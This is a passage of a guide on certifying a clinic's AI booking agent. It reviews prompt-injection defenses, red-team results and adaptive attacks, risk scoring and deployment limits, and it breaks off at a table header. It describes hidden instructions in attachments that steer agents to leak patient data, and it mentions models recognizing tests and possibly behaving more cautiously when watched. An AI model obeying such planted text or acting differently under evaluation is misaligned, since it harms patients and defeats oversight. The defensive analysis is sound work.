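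A line in the prompt is the easiest defense to add and probably the most popular. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports that the company's red team encountered this defense more often than any other. Sometimes a second model also judged the inputs or outputs. The team routinely got past both. Newer models were harder to manipulate, but the team thinks an attacker with enough time and skill can subvert nearly all of them.

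Weng, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured in *ARGUS* how little a prompt instruction achieves in a realistic case. They wrote 320 attacks on tasks that an agent can't complete from the request alone, such as "pay my latest electricity bill". The agent has to take direction from the bill to know what to pay, and the attacker's text is in the same bill and looks like part of it. The clinic's agent has the same difficulty when a patient writes, "Please book whatever the consultant recommends in the attached letter."

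| Defense | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 92.5% | 38.4% |
| Prompt instruction to treat outside text as data | 33.1% | 90.0% | 40.0% |
| InjecGuard, a trained detector | 12.8% | 90.0% | 28.1% |
| ToolFilter, a list of allowed tools drawn from the request | 8.8% | 65.0% | 35.3% |
| MELON, which re-runs the agent with part of its input masked | 1.6% | 65.0% | 10.9% |
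| ARGUS | 3.8% | 87.5% | 34.1% |

The agent with the prompt instruction did slightly worse than the agent with no defense. MELON let through the fewest attacks but also blocked much of the legitimate work.

Weng and colleagues designed ARGUS, a defense that checks the reasons for an agent's action by recording which text led to which step. A small model labels each passage the agent reads as benign or anomalous. Before any action that changes something, another small model traces each detail, such as the payee, back to the passages that support it. If any of those passages are anomalous, ARGUS checks whether the benign ones alone would justify the action. Finally, it compares the action with limits drawn from the user's request. A hidden "service charge" on the electricity bill fails because nothing else in the record supports it.

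These results look good, but the clinic should be careful with them. Only 40 tasks had no attacks, so the drop from 92.5 to 87.5 percent is a difference of two tasks. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and the same team designed both the benchmark and the defense. ARGUS also consists largely of language models. When the researchers removed the step that labels passages, the attack success rate rose from 3.8 to 25.0 percent, so most of the protection depends on how one model interprets the text.

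Weng and colleagues ran an adaptive test in which the original attack writers received ARGUS's full design and a record of how it had blocked each attack, then rewrote the attacks. The success rate rose to 5.9 percent, or 19 of 320 attacks. For messages that one agent hands to another, it rose from 2.5 to 15 percent. This is a fairly gentle test, because each rewritten attack got only one scored run, whereas a real attacker can keep trying until one works. ARGUS also can't detect forged documents, so it would treat payment of an entirely false invoice as supported by the evidence.

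### When the record itself is wrong

A judge can also approve a bad action when nobody is attacking. Suppose the clinic's agent may cancel routine check-ups on its own but needs a receptionist's approval to cancel follow-ups. If an appointment was changed from a check-up to a follow-up this morning and the agent still sees yesterday's label, a judge that looks only at the record will approve the cancellation.

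Delattre, Wang and Cao (2026), in *CAGE*, study this problem with financial transactions. In their example, an agent is about to approve a transaction with a risk score of 0.46. The record is labeled "credit check", for which the limit is 0.60. But the label may be out of date, and the score may come from a sanctions screen, for which the limit is 0.52. The score may also be off by up to 0.10. Either error alone is harmless, since 0.46 is below the sanctions limit of 0.52 and 0.56 is below the credit limit of 0.60. If both occur, the true score can be 0.56 against a limit of 0.52, and the agent approves a transaction it should have stopped.

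One certified gate tries every label that might be correct for the record, combines each with the worst score within the margin, and approves the action only if all the combinations pass. Researchers compared it with other gates on cases that looked safe but were unsafe under some plausible correction. The certified gate approved none of these cases, while an LLM judge with 32 billion parameters approved 92 percent. When the researchers told the judge about the possible errors, it still approved 44 percent on average, with a spread of 43 points either way.

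That zero is true by definition, since the test consisted of the cases that such a gate must refuse. An exact rule engine that checked only the record as shown approved all of them, so the judge's main fault was checking too little, and a more capable judge would not necessarily help. The result for the judge that was given the errors is more informative, because its decisions were still erratic.

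On ordinary transaction data, the certified gate approved only 57 percent of decisions itself and left the rest to people. It also needs a policy that a computer can run and a realistic limit on how wrong the data can be. In one test, data about ten seconds old had already drifted past that limit. The gate doesn't certify resistance to prompt injection. If a planted instruction makes the agent propose cancelling a patient's own check-up, and the record permits that, the gate allows the cancellation.

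### A fence around the tools

Some designs accept that the model may obey a planted instruction and arrange things so that it makes no difference. Dongol analyzes a simple one called a fence. Suppose a patient asks to move her Tuesday appointment to Thursday, and attaches a hospital letter for reception. With a fence, the clinic's agent would work like this:

1. Before anyone opens the letter, a trusted planner turns her request into fixed steps: find the Tuesday appointment, find a free slot on Thursday, move the appointment, send a confirmation, open the letter, and show reception a summary.
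2. An ordinary program runs these steps. The model does the language work, such as writing the summary, but can't skip or change a step.
3. A monitor, also ordinary software, checks every tool call and every attempt to open outside text.
4. When the program opens the letter, the monitor withdraws the tools for looking up, moving and cancelling appointments and for sending replies. It does this before the text reaches the model.
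5. The model reads the letter. If a hidden instruction tells it to send tomorrow's patient list somewhere, it may try, but the monitor refuses the call and the program goes on to the summary.

The order of the steps matters. In Dongol's examples, an agent that read the untrusted text before giving up its tools could still leak private data in between.

To define what the fence guarantees, Dongol compares the agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys untrusted text. Take two runs, *r*₁ and *r*₂, in which the clinic holds different secrets, σ₁ and σ₂. The attacker can tell the secrets apart if

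$$\mathrm{Sec}(r_1)=\sigma_1,\quad \mathrm{Sec}(r_2)=\sigma_2,\quad \mathrm{Act}(r_1)=\mathrm{Act}(r_2),\quad \mathrm{Obs}(r_1)\neq\mathrm{Obs}(r_2)$$

The attacker sends the same text both times (Act) but sees something different (Obs), and only the secret (Sec) can explain the difference. The agent is "relatively secure" if, whenever the attacker can tell two secrets apart this way, the reference agent could also have revealed the difference, so an injection doesn't let the attacker distinguish any additional secrets.

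Comparing an agent with a reference agent is useful because many agents disclose information on purpose. One of Dongol's examples is an assistant that sends its user's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. If a planted instruction makes it send the calendar, the verdict is still "secure", because the attacker learns nothing that an honest request would not have revealed. If the instruction makes it add a password reset code, which the reference agent never sends, the verdict is "leaks".

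Dongol proved that a fence makes every plan relatively secure, no matter how the model interprets the text. The proof covers instructions that each trigger a single tool call, and a model that obeys on a schedule fixed in advance. A proof assistant, software that verifies each step of a proof, checked the result. Claude Code helped write the proofs, but this matters little because the checking did not depend on Claude Code.

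Several assumptions would be hard for the clinic to meet. Every call and every reading of outside text must go through the monitor. The attacker must not see refusals. The model must retain nothing from one patient's session to the next once it gets its tools back. Sources that the plan trusts must be closed to attackers, which would exclude a calendar that accepts invitations from outsiders. The most awkward requirement is that the planner must receive a request it can trust, because patients write their requests in emails that may also contain forwarded text. A form on the clinic's website, with a separate field for attachments, would help. The clinic would also have to rebuild its agent, because the present one chooses each step as it goes and has no fixed plan to protect.

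The fence also makes the agent less useful. The agent loses its booking tool once it has read the consultant's letter, so it can't book what the letter recommends. If 11 percent of the clinic's 20,000 monthly messages have attachments and half of those require acting on the attachment, reception gets 1,100 messages a month. The security verdict would not reflect this drop in usefulness, since the reference agent loses the same tools. A monitor that refused every call would also be relatively secure, so the clinic has to measure completed tasks separately.

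### What a "secure" verdict covers

Dongol gives verdicts for 25 small example agents. A plain "secure" verdict covers only the attack in that example. For instance, one agent is allowed to fetch only a single approved web address. It is secure against the two planted emails in its example, but Dongol describes another instruction that would leak a secret through this agent. Only verdicts with a stated scope, such as "every attack", cover more than the attack in the example.

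The verdicts also concern leaks, not unwanted actions. If a letter makes the agent cancel the sender's own appointment and the attacker learns nothing, this kind of security is intact, though the patient has lost her appointment. (The fence would in fact stop this, because the monitor has withdrawn the cancellation tool, but the theorem isn't about it.)

The basic definition also has a gap. Suppose the reference agent answers one yes-or-no guess about a secret. An attacker could tell any two possible secrets apart by choosing the right guess. An injected instruction that reveals the whole secret therefore doesn't let the attacker distinguish any new pair, so the agent counts as secure, even though an honest exchange would have revealed only one answer. Dongol points this out and offers a stricter definition that closes the gap, and the fence meets it.

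CaMeL, a better-known design from 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the planner and tags data so that a program can check where it may go. In Dongol's simplified version, the tags stopped every leak but also blocked the honest reply. But when the plan chose between two harmless messages based on an answer from the model that had read the untrusted text, the choice leaked information. CaMeL's strict mode is intended to prevent this, but Dongol did not model it.

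### Permissions, approval and monitoring

The clinic can restrict permissions without redesigning the agent. In six months of testing agents, NVIDIA's red team kept finding the same four failures:

- Anyone on the internal network could use an agent that held one person's credentials.
- The agent had a tool that could run arbitrary code.
- Nothing limited its outgoing connections.
- It could read passwords and access keys in plain text.

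All four concern the software around the model. NVIDIA doesn't report how many agents it tested or how often each failure occurred, and it makes one of the sandboxes (closed environments for running code) that it recommends. But following its advice to enforce controls outside the model doesn't require buying anything. The team's experience shows that one limit is rarely enough. When an agent couldn't open outside connections, the testers sometimes got the credentials through the chat. The clinic's agent could leak information in a similar way, through its reply to the patient.

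Permissions can also change during a task. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) describes a gate that hides a dangerous tool from the model until a trusted step has authorized its use. The gate would hide the cancellation tool until the booking system had confirmed whose appointment it was. Iyer and Babu tested it on seven models, with 240 attacks on each. The attacker's call went through in 25 percent of trials when software showed the models whichever tool was useful for the next step, and in none of the trials with the gate.

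All seven models had the same 25 percent rate because of how Iyer and Babu built the benchmark. In 20 of the 80 tasks, the useful tool was also the dangerous one, and the models called it every time. The zero rate likewise comes from the gate's design, since a model can't call a tool it doesn't have. It would not hold if planted text could forge the authorization, for example if the agent recorded "patient has confirmed" because a letter contained those words. The gate also doesn't prevent misuse of a tool after a genuine authorization. Its penalty for risk needs to be set carefully, because when the penalty was too low, the gate blocked half of the tasks that legitimately needed a dangerous tool.

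Human approval can supply that authorization, but it should cover the exact action. In another of Dongol's examples, a user approves her reply to an email, and the approval lets the agent send one message of any content. A planted instruction can use that approval to send private data instead of her reply. If she approves the exact message, only that message can be sent, though the attacker may still learn a little from its timing. The clinic's receptionist should therefore approve "cancel Ms. Ito's follow-up on May 14 at 10:20", with the details taken from the booking system rather than from the agent's summary. This doesn't help if the receptionist has stopped reading the screen, a common problem in the research that Arora and colleagues cite.

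Monitoring detects harmful actions after they happen, so its value depends on whether anyone can undo the harm. If a clinic manager sees 40 cancellations in an hour, she can stop the agent and restore most of the appointments. If the agent has told a husband about his wife's HIV appointment, an alert only lets the clinic inform the wife sooner.

### Is "most of the time" enough?

Most available defenses against prompt injection work only some of the time, and people disagree about how much protection a statement may claim from them. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated. If that is right, the clinic should expect some planted instructions to succeed and limit what those instructions can do. The statement may include a detector, but no important claim should depend on it. NVIDIA's red team similarly advises prioritizing controls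 outside the model.

Defenders of layered security argue that no single layer has to be perfect, because an attack has to get past all of them. *SafeHarness* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds four layers into an agent, which filter incoming text, check each proposed action, restrict the tools, and save earlier states so that the agent can return to one. The layers also share information, so a suspected attack leads to stricter checks and fewer permissions. In tests, the system cut attack success by about 42 percent on average. If this is a relative cut, about 58 of every 100 formerly successful attacks would still work.

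The argument for layers also depends on how often they fail together. Suppose each of two detectors misses 10 percent of attacks. The share that gets past both is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{first misses}) \times P(\text{second misses, given that the first missed})$$

If two detectors each miss 10 percent of attacks and fail independently, 1 percent of attacks get past both (0.10 × 0.10). But an attack that fools one model often has features that fool another, such as careful wording that fits the rest of the document. If the second detector misses 60 percent of the attacks the first one missed, 6 percent get past both (0.10 × 0.60). Testing each detector separately would not reveal this problem, because the second detector's overall miss rate can still be 10 percent.

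The clinic's vendor could measure this overlap by running both detectors on the same attacks. With 200 attack letters, the first might miss 20 and the second might miss 12 of those 20, so 6 percent of the letters would get past both. Twenty letters is a small sample, and the true share of the first detector's misses that the second also misses could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 81 percent. Layers of different kinds should overlap less. For example, a letter that gets past a detector doesn't affect the booking system's check on who owns an appointment. In SafeHarness, by contrast, both the text filter and the action check can use a language model as a judge, so they may miss some of the same attacks.

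Much of the disagreement comes from treating accidents and attacks alike. Permissions can't determine whether "I've been a bit off since the new tablets" mentions a symptom, so the clinic has to rely on a model for that or not use the agent. If the model missed 1 percent of such messages in a good test, it will probably miss about 1 percent next month, because patients aren't trying to fool it. But a detector that stopped 99 percent of malicious letters in a test may stop far fewer of the next hundred if the attacker has learned what gets through.

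The clinic can reasonably rely on a model-based defense against ordinary mistakes, at the rate it measured on its own messages. Against attacks, it should rely on such a defense only where a miss does little harm, as when the agent moves the sender's own routine check-up to the wrong day. For serious harms, such as revealing another patient's appointment, the claim should still hold if every model involved does what the attacker wants. This may slightly understate the value of detectors, because many attackers send the same text unchanged to thousands of organizations, and a detector will stop much of that. The clinic can report the detection rate as long as it specifies that the figure is for known attacks.

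### What a defense entry should contain

The statement should give the same seven facts about every defense. Here are two invented entries, one for a defense the clinic relies on and one for a defense it only lists.

| Field | Ownership check (relied on) | Attachment detector (listed) |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | The agent reveals or cancels another patient's appointment | A hidden instruction in an attachment steers the agent |
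| Mechanism | The tools work only on the record that matches the sender's address | A second model scans each attachment and holds back suspicious ones |
| Where enforced | In the booking system, outside the agent | In the vendor's software, before the agent reads the file |
| Evidence | 500 attempts on the clinic's own system, all refused | 20 of 200 known attacks missed in the vendor's test, with no adaptive attacks |
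| Assumptions | One patient per address, and no route around the booking system | New attacks resemble the ones in the test |
| Owner | The clinic's IT manager | The vendor, with a monthly check by the clinic's manager |
| When it fails | The agent stops handling appointments | Attachments go to reception unopened |

The evidence field should also show whether anyone adjusted the defense after seeing the test cases. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) reports that a rule-based system with an optional LLM judge reached the right verdict in 96.7 percent of 630 scenarios. Yang had already patched the rules before obtaining this figure and explicitly declines to present it as a result on unseen cases. A vendor that quoted only the percentage would make the defense look much better than the evidence supports.

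If the judge is unreachable or the checking software crashes, Yang's system sends the action for review instead of allowing it, and 13 automated tests confirm this. But if the judge goes down at two in the morning and nobody is at the clinic to review messages, they all wait in a queue until reception opens, including one from a patient with chest pain. The entry therefore needs a second line on who gets a call when the queue starts to grow, and the automatic reply should tell patients not to wait for an answer in an emergency.

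## How to assess residual risk and state its severity

The clinic's agent will sometimes fail even when every defense works as described, and the statement has to rate the severity and likelihood of each failure separately. A single combined rating might be "medium" both for frequent wrong bookings and for a message about chest pain that the agent misreads once in five years. But the clinic needs an easier way to correct wrong bookings and a nurse to handle missed chest pain.

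### Before and after the defenses

The clinic should also rate each risk twice, once without defenses and once with them in place. Suppose two risks are both rated low with defenses, but only one of them was severe before the booking system began to check who owns each appointment. A reader who sees only the final ratings can't tell which risk would become severe again if that check failed.

*MIL-STD-882E* (Gill, 2012) explains the names that the US Defense Department's system safety standard gives these ratings. "Initial risk" is the first assessment of a hazard and stays fixed as a baseline. "Target risk" is the level that a program plans to reach by adding safeguards. "Event risk" is the risk of one configuration in one use, such as a test flight. The standard dropped the term "residual risk" in response to a department policy that somebody must accept a risk before the system exposes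 people to it. That policy concerns the risk when people are exposed, but "residual" can easily come to mean the risk that will remain after the next upgrade. If the vendor has promised the clinic a better detector for June, a statement signed in March has to rate the risk without it.

Most defenses change only the likelihood of harm. A detector that catches nine out of ten planted instructions makes a leak of tomorrow's patient list rarer, but a leak would still expose the whole list. To lower the severity, the clinic has to limit what the agent can reach or how much it can do. If the lookup tool returns one record per message, a successful attack exposes one patient instead of 80. If replies give the date and time of a visit but not the department, a husband who reads his wife's email learns that she has a visit on Tuesday at 10:20, but not that it is at the HIV clinic. Such limits work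 only if ordinary software enforces them.

### Scales a deployer could use

MIL-STD-882E has four severity categories: catastrophic, critical, marginal and negligible. Its definitions concern deaths, injuries, environmental damage and large financial losses, so a clinic would have to write its own, perhaps like this:

| Category | What it means at the clinic |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A patient dies or suffers lasting harm because nobody saw a message in time |
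| Critical | Treatment comes late, or somebody learns a fact about a patient's health that could hurt her |
| Marginal | A patient loses a day's work or waits weeks longer for a routine visit |
| Negligible | A phone call puts it right |

The military standard then combines severity with probability into four risk levels, and department policy determines who may accept each one. According to Gill, a program manager may accept Medium and Low risks, but Serious risks require a more senior official, and High risks require the head of acquisition for that part of the department. A representative of the users must also formally agree to accept Serious and High risks. The clinic could similarly let its manager accept minor risks and have the doctors who own the practice decide on critical ones after hearing from a patient representative. Without this division, the person who promised the receptionists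 fewer phone calls could accept every risk herself.

ISO 14971, which makers of medical devices use, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, according to Scilife, a software vendor. The standard requires criteria for acceptable risk, according to iTeh Standards' *Medical devices*. Manufacturers choose these criteria themselves because acceptability depends on the device's context and intended use, as ISO explains. The booking agent is probably not a medical device, but the clinic can still write down its criteria before it sees any test results. One criterion might be "We accept no critical risk that only a model's judgment prevents."

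For security flaws in agents, OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, offers a scoring system called AIVSS, now at version 0.8. It starts from the flaw's score under CVSS, a widely used scale from 0 to 10 for software vulnerabilities, and adds an uplift for the features of the agent:

$$\text{AIVSS} = \left[B + (10 - B) \times \frac{F}{10} \times T\right] \times M$$

*B* is the CVSS score. *F* is the sum of ten ratings, each 0, 0.5 or 1, for features such as autonomy, tools and memory. *T* is 1.00 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists, and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. *M* is 1.00 for weak or no mitigation, 0.83 for partial and 0.67 for strong.

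Suppose hidden instructions can make the clinic's agent reveal another patient's appointment, and this flaw has a CVSS score of 6.0. The agent acts alone and takes orders in natural language (1 point each), and five other features are present to a limited degree (0.5 each), so *F* is 4.5. With a working demonstration and no mitigation, the score is 6.0 + 4.0 × 0.45 × 0.97, or 7.7, which OWASP classes as High. Strong mitigation lowers it to 5.2, or Medium.

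Mitigation can't lower the score any further, because no defense takes off more than a third. Even if the booking system made this leak impossible, the flaw would still score 5.2. The same reduction would take the worst possible flaw from 10.0 to 6.7, which is also Medium. OWASP calls the limit of 0.67 provisional and plans to adjust it as organizations report how well their mitigations work. The score also combines how bad a leak would be with how easily an attacker could cause it, so the clinic can't copy the score into a severity field. Whatever the score, if most of it comes from the uplift, OWASP's advice to restrict the agent's autonomy or tools instead of concentrating on the underlying flaw is useful.

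*AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) rates the agent as a whole. Its "bill of materials" is a structured list of what an agent can access, remember, change and delegate, and a set of rules turns the list into a score out of 100. The score is based on autonomy, the riskiest tool, the sensitivity of the data, external exposure, lasting memory, and weak governance, such as missing approval steps or logs. Dutta and Moharir filled in the list for 13 open-source agents. Seven landed in the "high-risk quadrant", meaning they combine high autonomy with powerful tools. Dutta and Moharir stress that this only tells reviewers where to look first and is not a safety verdict.

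In Dutta and Moharir's scoring, however, only one of the 13 agents, AutoGPT with 71 points, reached the High band, and none reached Critical. When they scored the agents again with a different formula, the two rankings were similar (a correlation of 0.73), but only six agents (46 percent) kept the same label. Whether an agent counts as "High" therefore depends heavily on the chosen thresholds. The clinic could use the list to check that it hasn't overlooked a permission, but the score is the same whether a follow-up or a check-up is lost.

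### Why a risk matrix can get the order wrong

Many organizations combine severity and likelihood in a risk matrix, a table with severity on one axis, likelihood on the other, and a risk level or color in each cell. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that a matrix can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) works through Cox's example of two fuel leaks. The first spills an ounce five times an hour, and the second spills ten pounds once a week. Under an older version of the military standard, both arguably get the highest frequency rating, but a one-ounce spill counts as negligible, so the matrix rates the first leak Medium and the second High. Yet the first leak spills 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

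According to Cox, a matrix can even do worse than chance if the likelier risks on a list tend to be milder. Suppose a four-cell matrix rates likelihood and severity from 0 to 1 and counts anything above 0.5 as high. A risk is Low if neither rating is high, Medium if one is, and High if both are. If the two ratings always add up to 0.75, a risk rated 0.375 on both is Low, and the product of its ratings is 0.14. A risk with a likelihood of 0.6 and a severity of 0.15 is Medium, but its product is only 0.09. Every Medium risk on this list has a product below 0.125, and every Low risk has a product of at least 0.125. The matrix therefore ranks every pair of Medium and Low risks in the wrong order, while random guessing would get about half of them right.

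Such lists are common (Eight to Late blog, 2009), and the clinic's list is one of them, with many small booking errors and a few rare disasters. Cox thinks a matrix can still meet a modest standard, which is that every risk in its top level should be larger than every risk in its bottom level. The four-cell matrix meets this standard because High risks have products above 0.25 and Low risks have products below it, so its problems all involve the middle level.

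Talbot (2018), a risk management practitioner, replies that matrices are good for getting timely results from a workshop and presenting them, though he accepts that inexperienced or biased people can produce misleading ratings. A better defense is that the clinic can't measure its risks the way somebody could measure the fuel. It doesn't know how often attackers will write, and it has no common unit for adding a disclosed HIV appointment to a wasted trip. A patient may also reasonably think that one such disclosure is worse than any number of wrong bookings, in which case multiplying the two ratings gives the wrong order too. Cox asks for caution and careful explanations of the judgments built into a matrix, but he doesn't ask people to stop using matrices.

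The clinic can therefore use a matrix in a meeting to decide what to work on first. In the statement, it should give the severity and likelihood, with reasons for each, and leave out the matrix color.

### What a clean test shows

Suppose the booking system did not check whose record a message may open. The agent could then read every patient's appointments, and only the model's training and a detector would stop a planted instruction from getting them disclosed. Testers send 300 letters, each with a different hidden instruction to put another patient's appointment in the reply, and none of the instructions works. How high could the true success rate still be?

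Call the rate *p*. If the tests are independent, the chance that all *n* attacks fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which this chance has fallen to 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, and −ln 0.05 is 2.996. For 300 clean tests, the bound is about 1 percent. If the true rate were higher, 300 clean tests would happen less than one time in 20. The true rate may be much lower, but these tests can't show that.

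One percent sounds small until somebody keeps trying. The chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

If the clinic gets 50 hostile letters a month and each has a 1 percent chance of causing a disclosure, the chance of at least one disclosure that month is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39.5 percent. Over a year it is 99.8 percent. The figure of 50 is invented. A real clinic would have to guess its own figure from what its detector catches, and an attacker with a script could send 50 letters in a minute.

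To claim a disclosure rate below 1 in 10,000 per attempt, the clinic would need about 30,000 clean tests. Even at that rate, a year of hostile letters would have a 5.8 percent chance of causing a disclosure. RobotCorp wanted a stricter limit of 1 in 10,000 over three months of use. With 150 hostile letters in three months, the clinic would need about 4.5 million clean tests to claim that.

If one of 300 attempts causes a leak, the bound rises to about 1.6 percent. If the vendor then patches the agent and repeats the test with the same 300 letters, a run with no leaks would prove little, because the vendor wrote the patch to stop one of those letters.

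### The same risk after limiting access

Now the clinic changes the booking system so that the agent's tools open only the verified sender's record. It does not change the model or the detector.

| | Any record open | Only the sender's record open |
|---|---|---|
| How often a planted instruction works | Up to about 1% of attempts | Up to about 1% of attempts |
| What it can reveal | Any patient's appointments | The sender's own appointments |
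| Who gets the reply | The sender's registered address | The sender's registered address |
| Severity of the disclosure | Critical | Negligible |

The model is as easy to fool as before, but when fooled, it can now give patients only information they are entitled to. The clinic no longer needs to claim that planted instructions rarely work, so it doesn't need the 30,000 tests.

It does need to claim that the booking system's check works. All 500 attempts to open somebody else's record on the clinic's own system failed. The rule of three therefore puts the upper limit on the success rate at 3/500, or 0.6 percent, and at that rate 50 attempts a month would give a 26 percent chance of a disclosure. That estimate isn't credible because the rule treats each attempt as independent, whereas software that has refused a request will normally refuse the same request again. The danger is a route that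 the testers never tried, such as a search by phone number, where every attempt might succeed. The rating therefore depends less on the number of attempts than on the argument that they covered every route.

The limit also does not protect against people who can use a patient's mailbox, so the clinic has to rate that risk separately. Its severity is still critical for some patients.

### When the bounds fail

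The bound of 1 percent for the 300 letters holds only if the letters are independent. If they are 30 ideas in ten versions each, and all versions of an idea succeed or fail together, the clinic has in effect run only 30 tests, and the bound is about 10 percent.

Attackers also adapt, as the adaptive tests of ARGUS showed, so their letters are not a random draw from the testers' collection. Once a letter works, its author can send it again, and the formula for *k* attempts no longer applies.

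Tests also differ from real use in the complexity of their records, as well as in the languages and attachments they cover. For example, testers might invent patients with one appointment each, while a real patient may have 12 years of visits and two surnames.

Finally, a model may behave differently when it is being tested. Developers and outside evaluators have reported models recognizing, in their written reasoning, that they were being evaluated. If 300 letters about "Test Patient" arrive in one afternoon, a model might handle them more cautiously than ordinary mail, and another 30,000 letters like them would not reveal the difference. The clinic can spread its tests over several weeks and give the invented patients believable names and histories, but it still can't be sure that the model treats them as real.

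### Numbers or reasoned ratings

People who want numbers object that "low" means different things to a security engineer and a patient, and that nobody can show a rating of "low" to be wrong. In contrast, a bound of 1 percent on the attack success rate looks wrong if five of the next 100 attempts succeed.

Zhang and Kang, in *Certifying LLM Agent Risks in Diverse Scenarios*, a paper for a 2026 workshop, want to certify bounds of this kind for agents in general. They score each run from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe) and look for a figure that the true average risk *R* stays below with a chosen confidence. One of their methods uses Hoeffding's inequality:

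$$R \le \hat{R}_n + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here *R̂ₙ* is the average score in *n* tests, and δ is the accepted chance of being wrong. The inequality holds for any scores between 0 and 1, but this generality makes the bound much looser. With δ at 5 percent, the clinic's 300 clean tests would give a bound of 7.8 percent instead of 1 percent.

Zhang and Kang's conformal method sorts the scores of earlier runs and uses them to bound the score of the next one. This helps little with pass-or-fail tests, where the bound can only be 0 or 1. Their online method keeps recalculating from recent runs, which would suit a clinic that wants to notice a slow decline, if someone can identify which recent replies leaked information. They tested these methods on coding and web-browsing agents, but some of the bounds they report don't follow from their formulas, so the approach is more useful than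 the figures. They also acknowledge that conformal guarantees can fail when conditions in use differ from those in the tests.

Stating such assumptions openly helps readers. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) lists independent sampling among the unproved assumptions that a certificate may depend on, so that a reader who doubts the assumption can reject the certificate. The clinic can do the same in a sentence: "This bound assumes that the 300 letters were independent and that attackers use similar ones."

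People who accept only reasoned ratings object that attackers don't act at random. The 39.5 percent above combines a bound from tests with a guess about how many letters will arrive, and reporting it to three digits makes the guess look like a measurement. These critics would prefer the clinic to write, "An attacker who keeps trying will probably succeed." For the agent with access to every record, that sentence is more useful than the percentage. But reasons are easier to manipulate than numbers, and a manager who has already paid the vendor can usually find reasons to rate the risk "low".

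For accidents, the clinic should mostly trust the numbers. For attacks, it should report the number of tests and the bound as evidence about known attacks, then rate the likelihood by what a persistent attacker could do. In the disclosure example, a manager who saw only "at most 1 percent" might accept the risk, while one who considered a persistent attacker would restrict access first.

### What official rules require

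The 2023 AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, is voluntary. It recommends that organizations document residual risk for the people who acquire and use the system, but it doesn't prescribe how much risk is tolerable. Its four functions are Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. OWASP presents its scores as one input to Measure, and as an aid under Manage for deciding whether to keep using an agent, limit its features or stop using it.

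Article 9 of the EU's AI Act is binding, but only on providers of high-risk systems, so it would probably not cover the booking agent. As reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 9*, it requires measures that bring both the residual risk of each hazard and the overall residual risk to a level "judged to be acceptable". The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible, then add controls for the risks it can't eliminate and provide information and training for deployers. A vendor covered by the article therefore can't just warn clinics about a leak that it could have prevented through design. However, paragraph 3, in the copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu, restricts the article to risks that design, development or technical information can reasonably reduce.

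The clinic should adopt the requirement to judge overall risk, because small risks add up. If 12 independent failures each have a 5 percent chance of happening in a month, the chance of at least one is 46 percent. A list of individual ratings would not show this, because nobody can say how many Low risks are equivalent to a Medium risk.

The Act gives no number for "acceptable". *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* connects the term to ALARP, a principle from safety regulation that requires organizations to make a risk "as low as reasonably practicable". On that reading, the clinic couldn't stop at a tolerable level if an easy measure would lower the risk further. Leaving the department out of replies takes almost no effort, so the clinic would need a good reason not to do it.

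### What a risk entry contains

Each entry in the statement should describe one outcome, so lost check-ups and lost follow-ups get separate entries. An entry gives the outcome's severity and likelihood before and after the defenses, and names the defenses that account for any difference.

Confidence needs a separate field, because it describes the evidence rather than the risk. The clinic may rate one risk as unlikely after 500 tests on its own system and another as unlikely because the vendor's salesman said so. Here is an invented entry for the people who can use a patient's mailbox:

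| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Somebody who can use a patient's email account learns when she has an appointment |
| Who is harmed | The patient, above all if that person is a controlling partner |
| Severity before defenses | Critical for any patient with a sensitive appointment, because the reply would name the department |
| Severity after defenses | Critical for a patient who must hide that she sees a doctor at all, marginal for most others |
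| Likelihood before defenses | Almost every such request would succeed, including requests from shared addresses |
| Likelihood after defenses | Almost every request from an individual account still succeeds, and the number of people who will try is unknown |
| Defenses it depends on | Replies leave out the department, and receptionists handle all messages from shared addresses |
| Evidence | With permission, staff sent 20 requests from colleagues' accounts and got an answer every time |
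| Confidence | High that it can happen, low about how often it will |
| Not tested | Whether patients notice such a request if the other person deletes the reply |

The "not tested" field must never be blank. If the clinic can't think of anything to put there, it should ask somebody who didn't build or buy the agent. A patient who recognizes her own situation in this entry can ask reception to phone her instead of using the agent.

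## When the agent must not be deployed

None of the clinic's defenses protect a woman who has to hide from her partner that she sees a doctor. If he reads her email, any reply from the agent could endanger her, however little it contains. The clinic could let patients ask to be contacted only by phone, mark their records, and add a line to the statement: "The agent must not reply to a patient whose record is marked 'phone only'." A receptionist would then phone her, and the agent would not even confirm that her message arrived.

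### Where restrictions come from

That restriction follows from a residual risk that the clinic judged unacceptable. Others can follow from an assumption behind a defense, or from a law or contract. The clinic's manager can derive most of the list from documents she already has, by asking under what conditions the clinic would accept each risk and what would make each defense's assumptions false. For example, the ownership check assumes that there is no route around the booking system, so if the system's supplier adds a new way to search for patients, the agent has to stop until somebody has tested the new search.

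The certification statement should give the source of each restriction, because otherwise nobody can tell when the restriction is no longer necessary. Suppose a manager writes "no cancellations after 6 p.m." without giving a reason, and then leaves. Her successor can't tell whether the rule protects anyone and will probably drop it when work gets busy.

A restriction also has to be checkable, meaning that two people who look at the same facts should agree on whether the agent may run. For example, it should require that a nurse has signed in rather than that there is "adequate staffing", because people can disagree about what counts as adequate.

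| Kind | Restriction on the clinic's agent | Source | Check |
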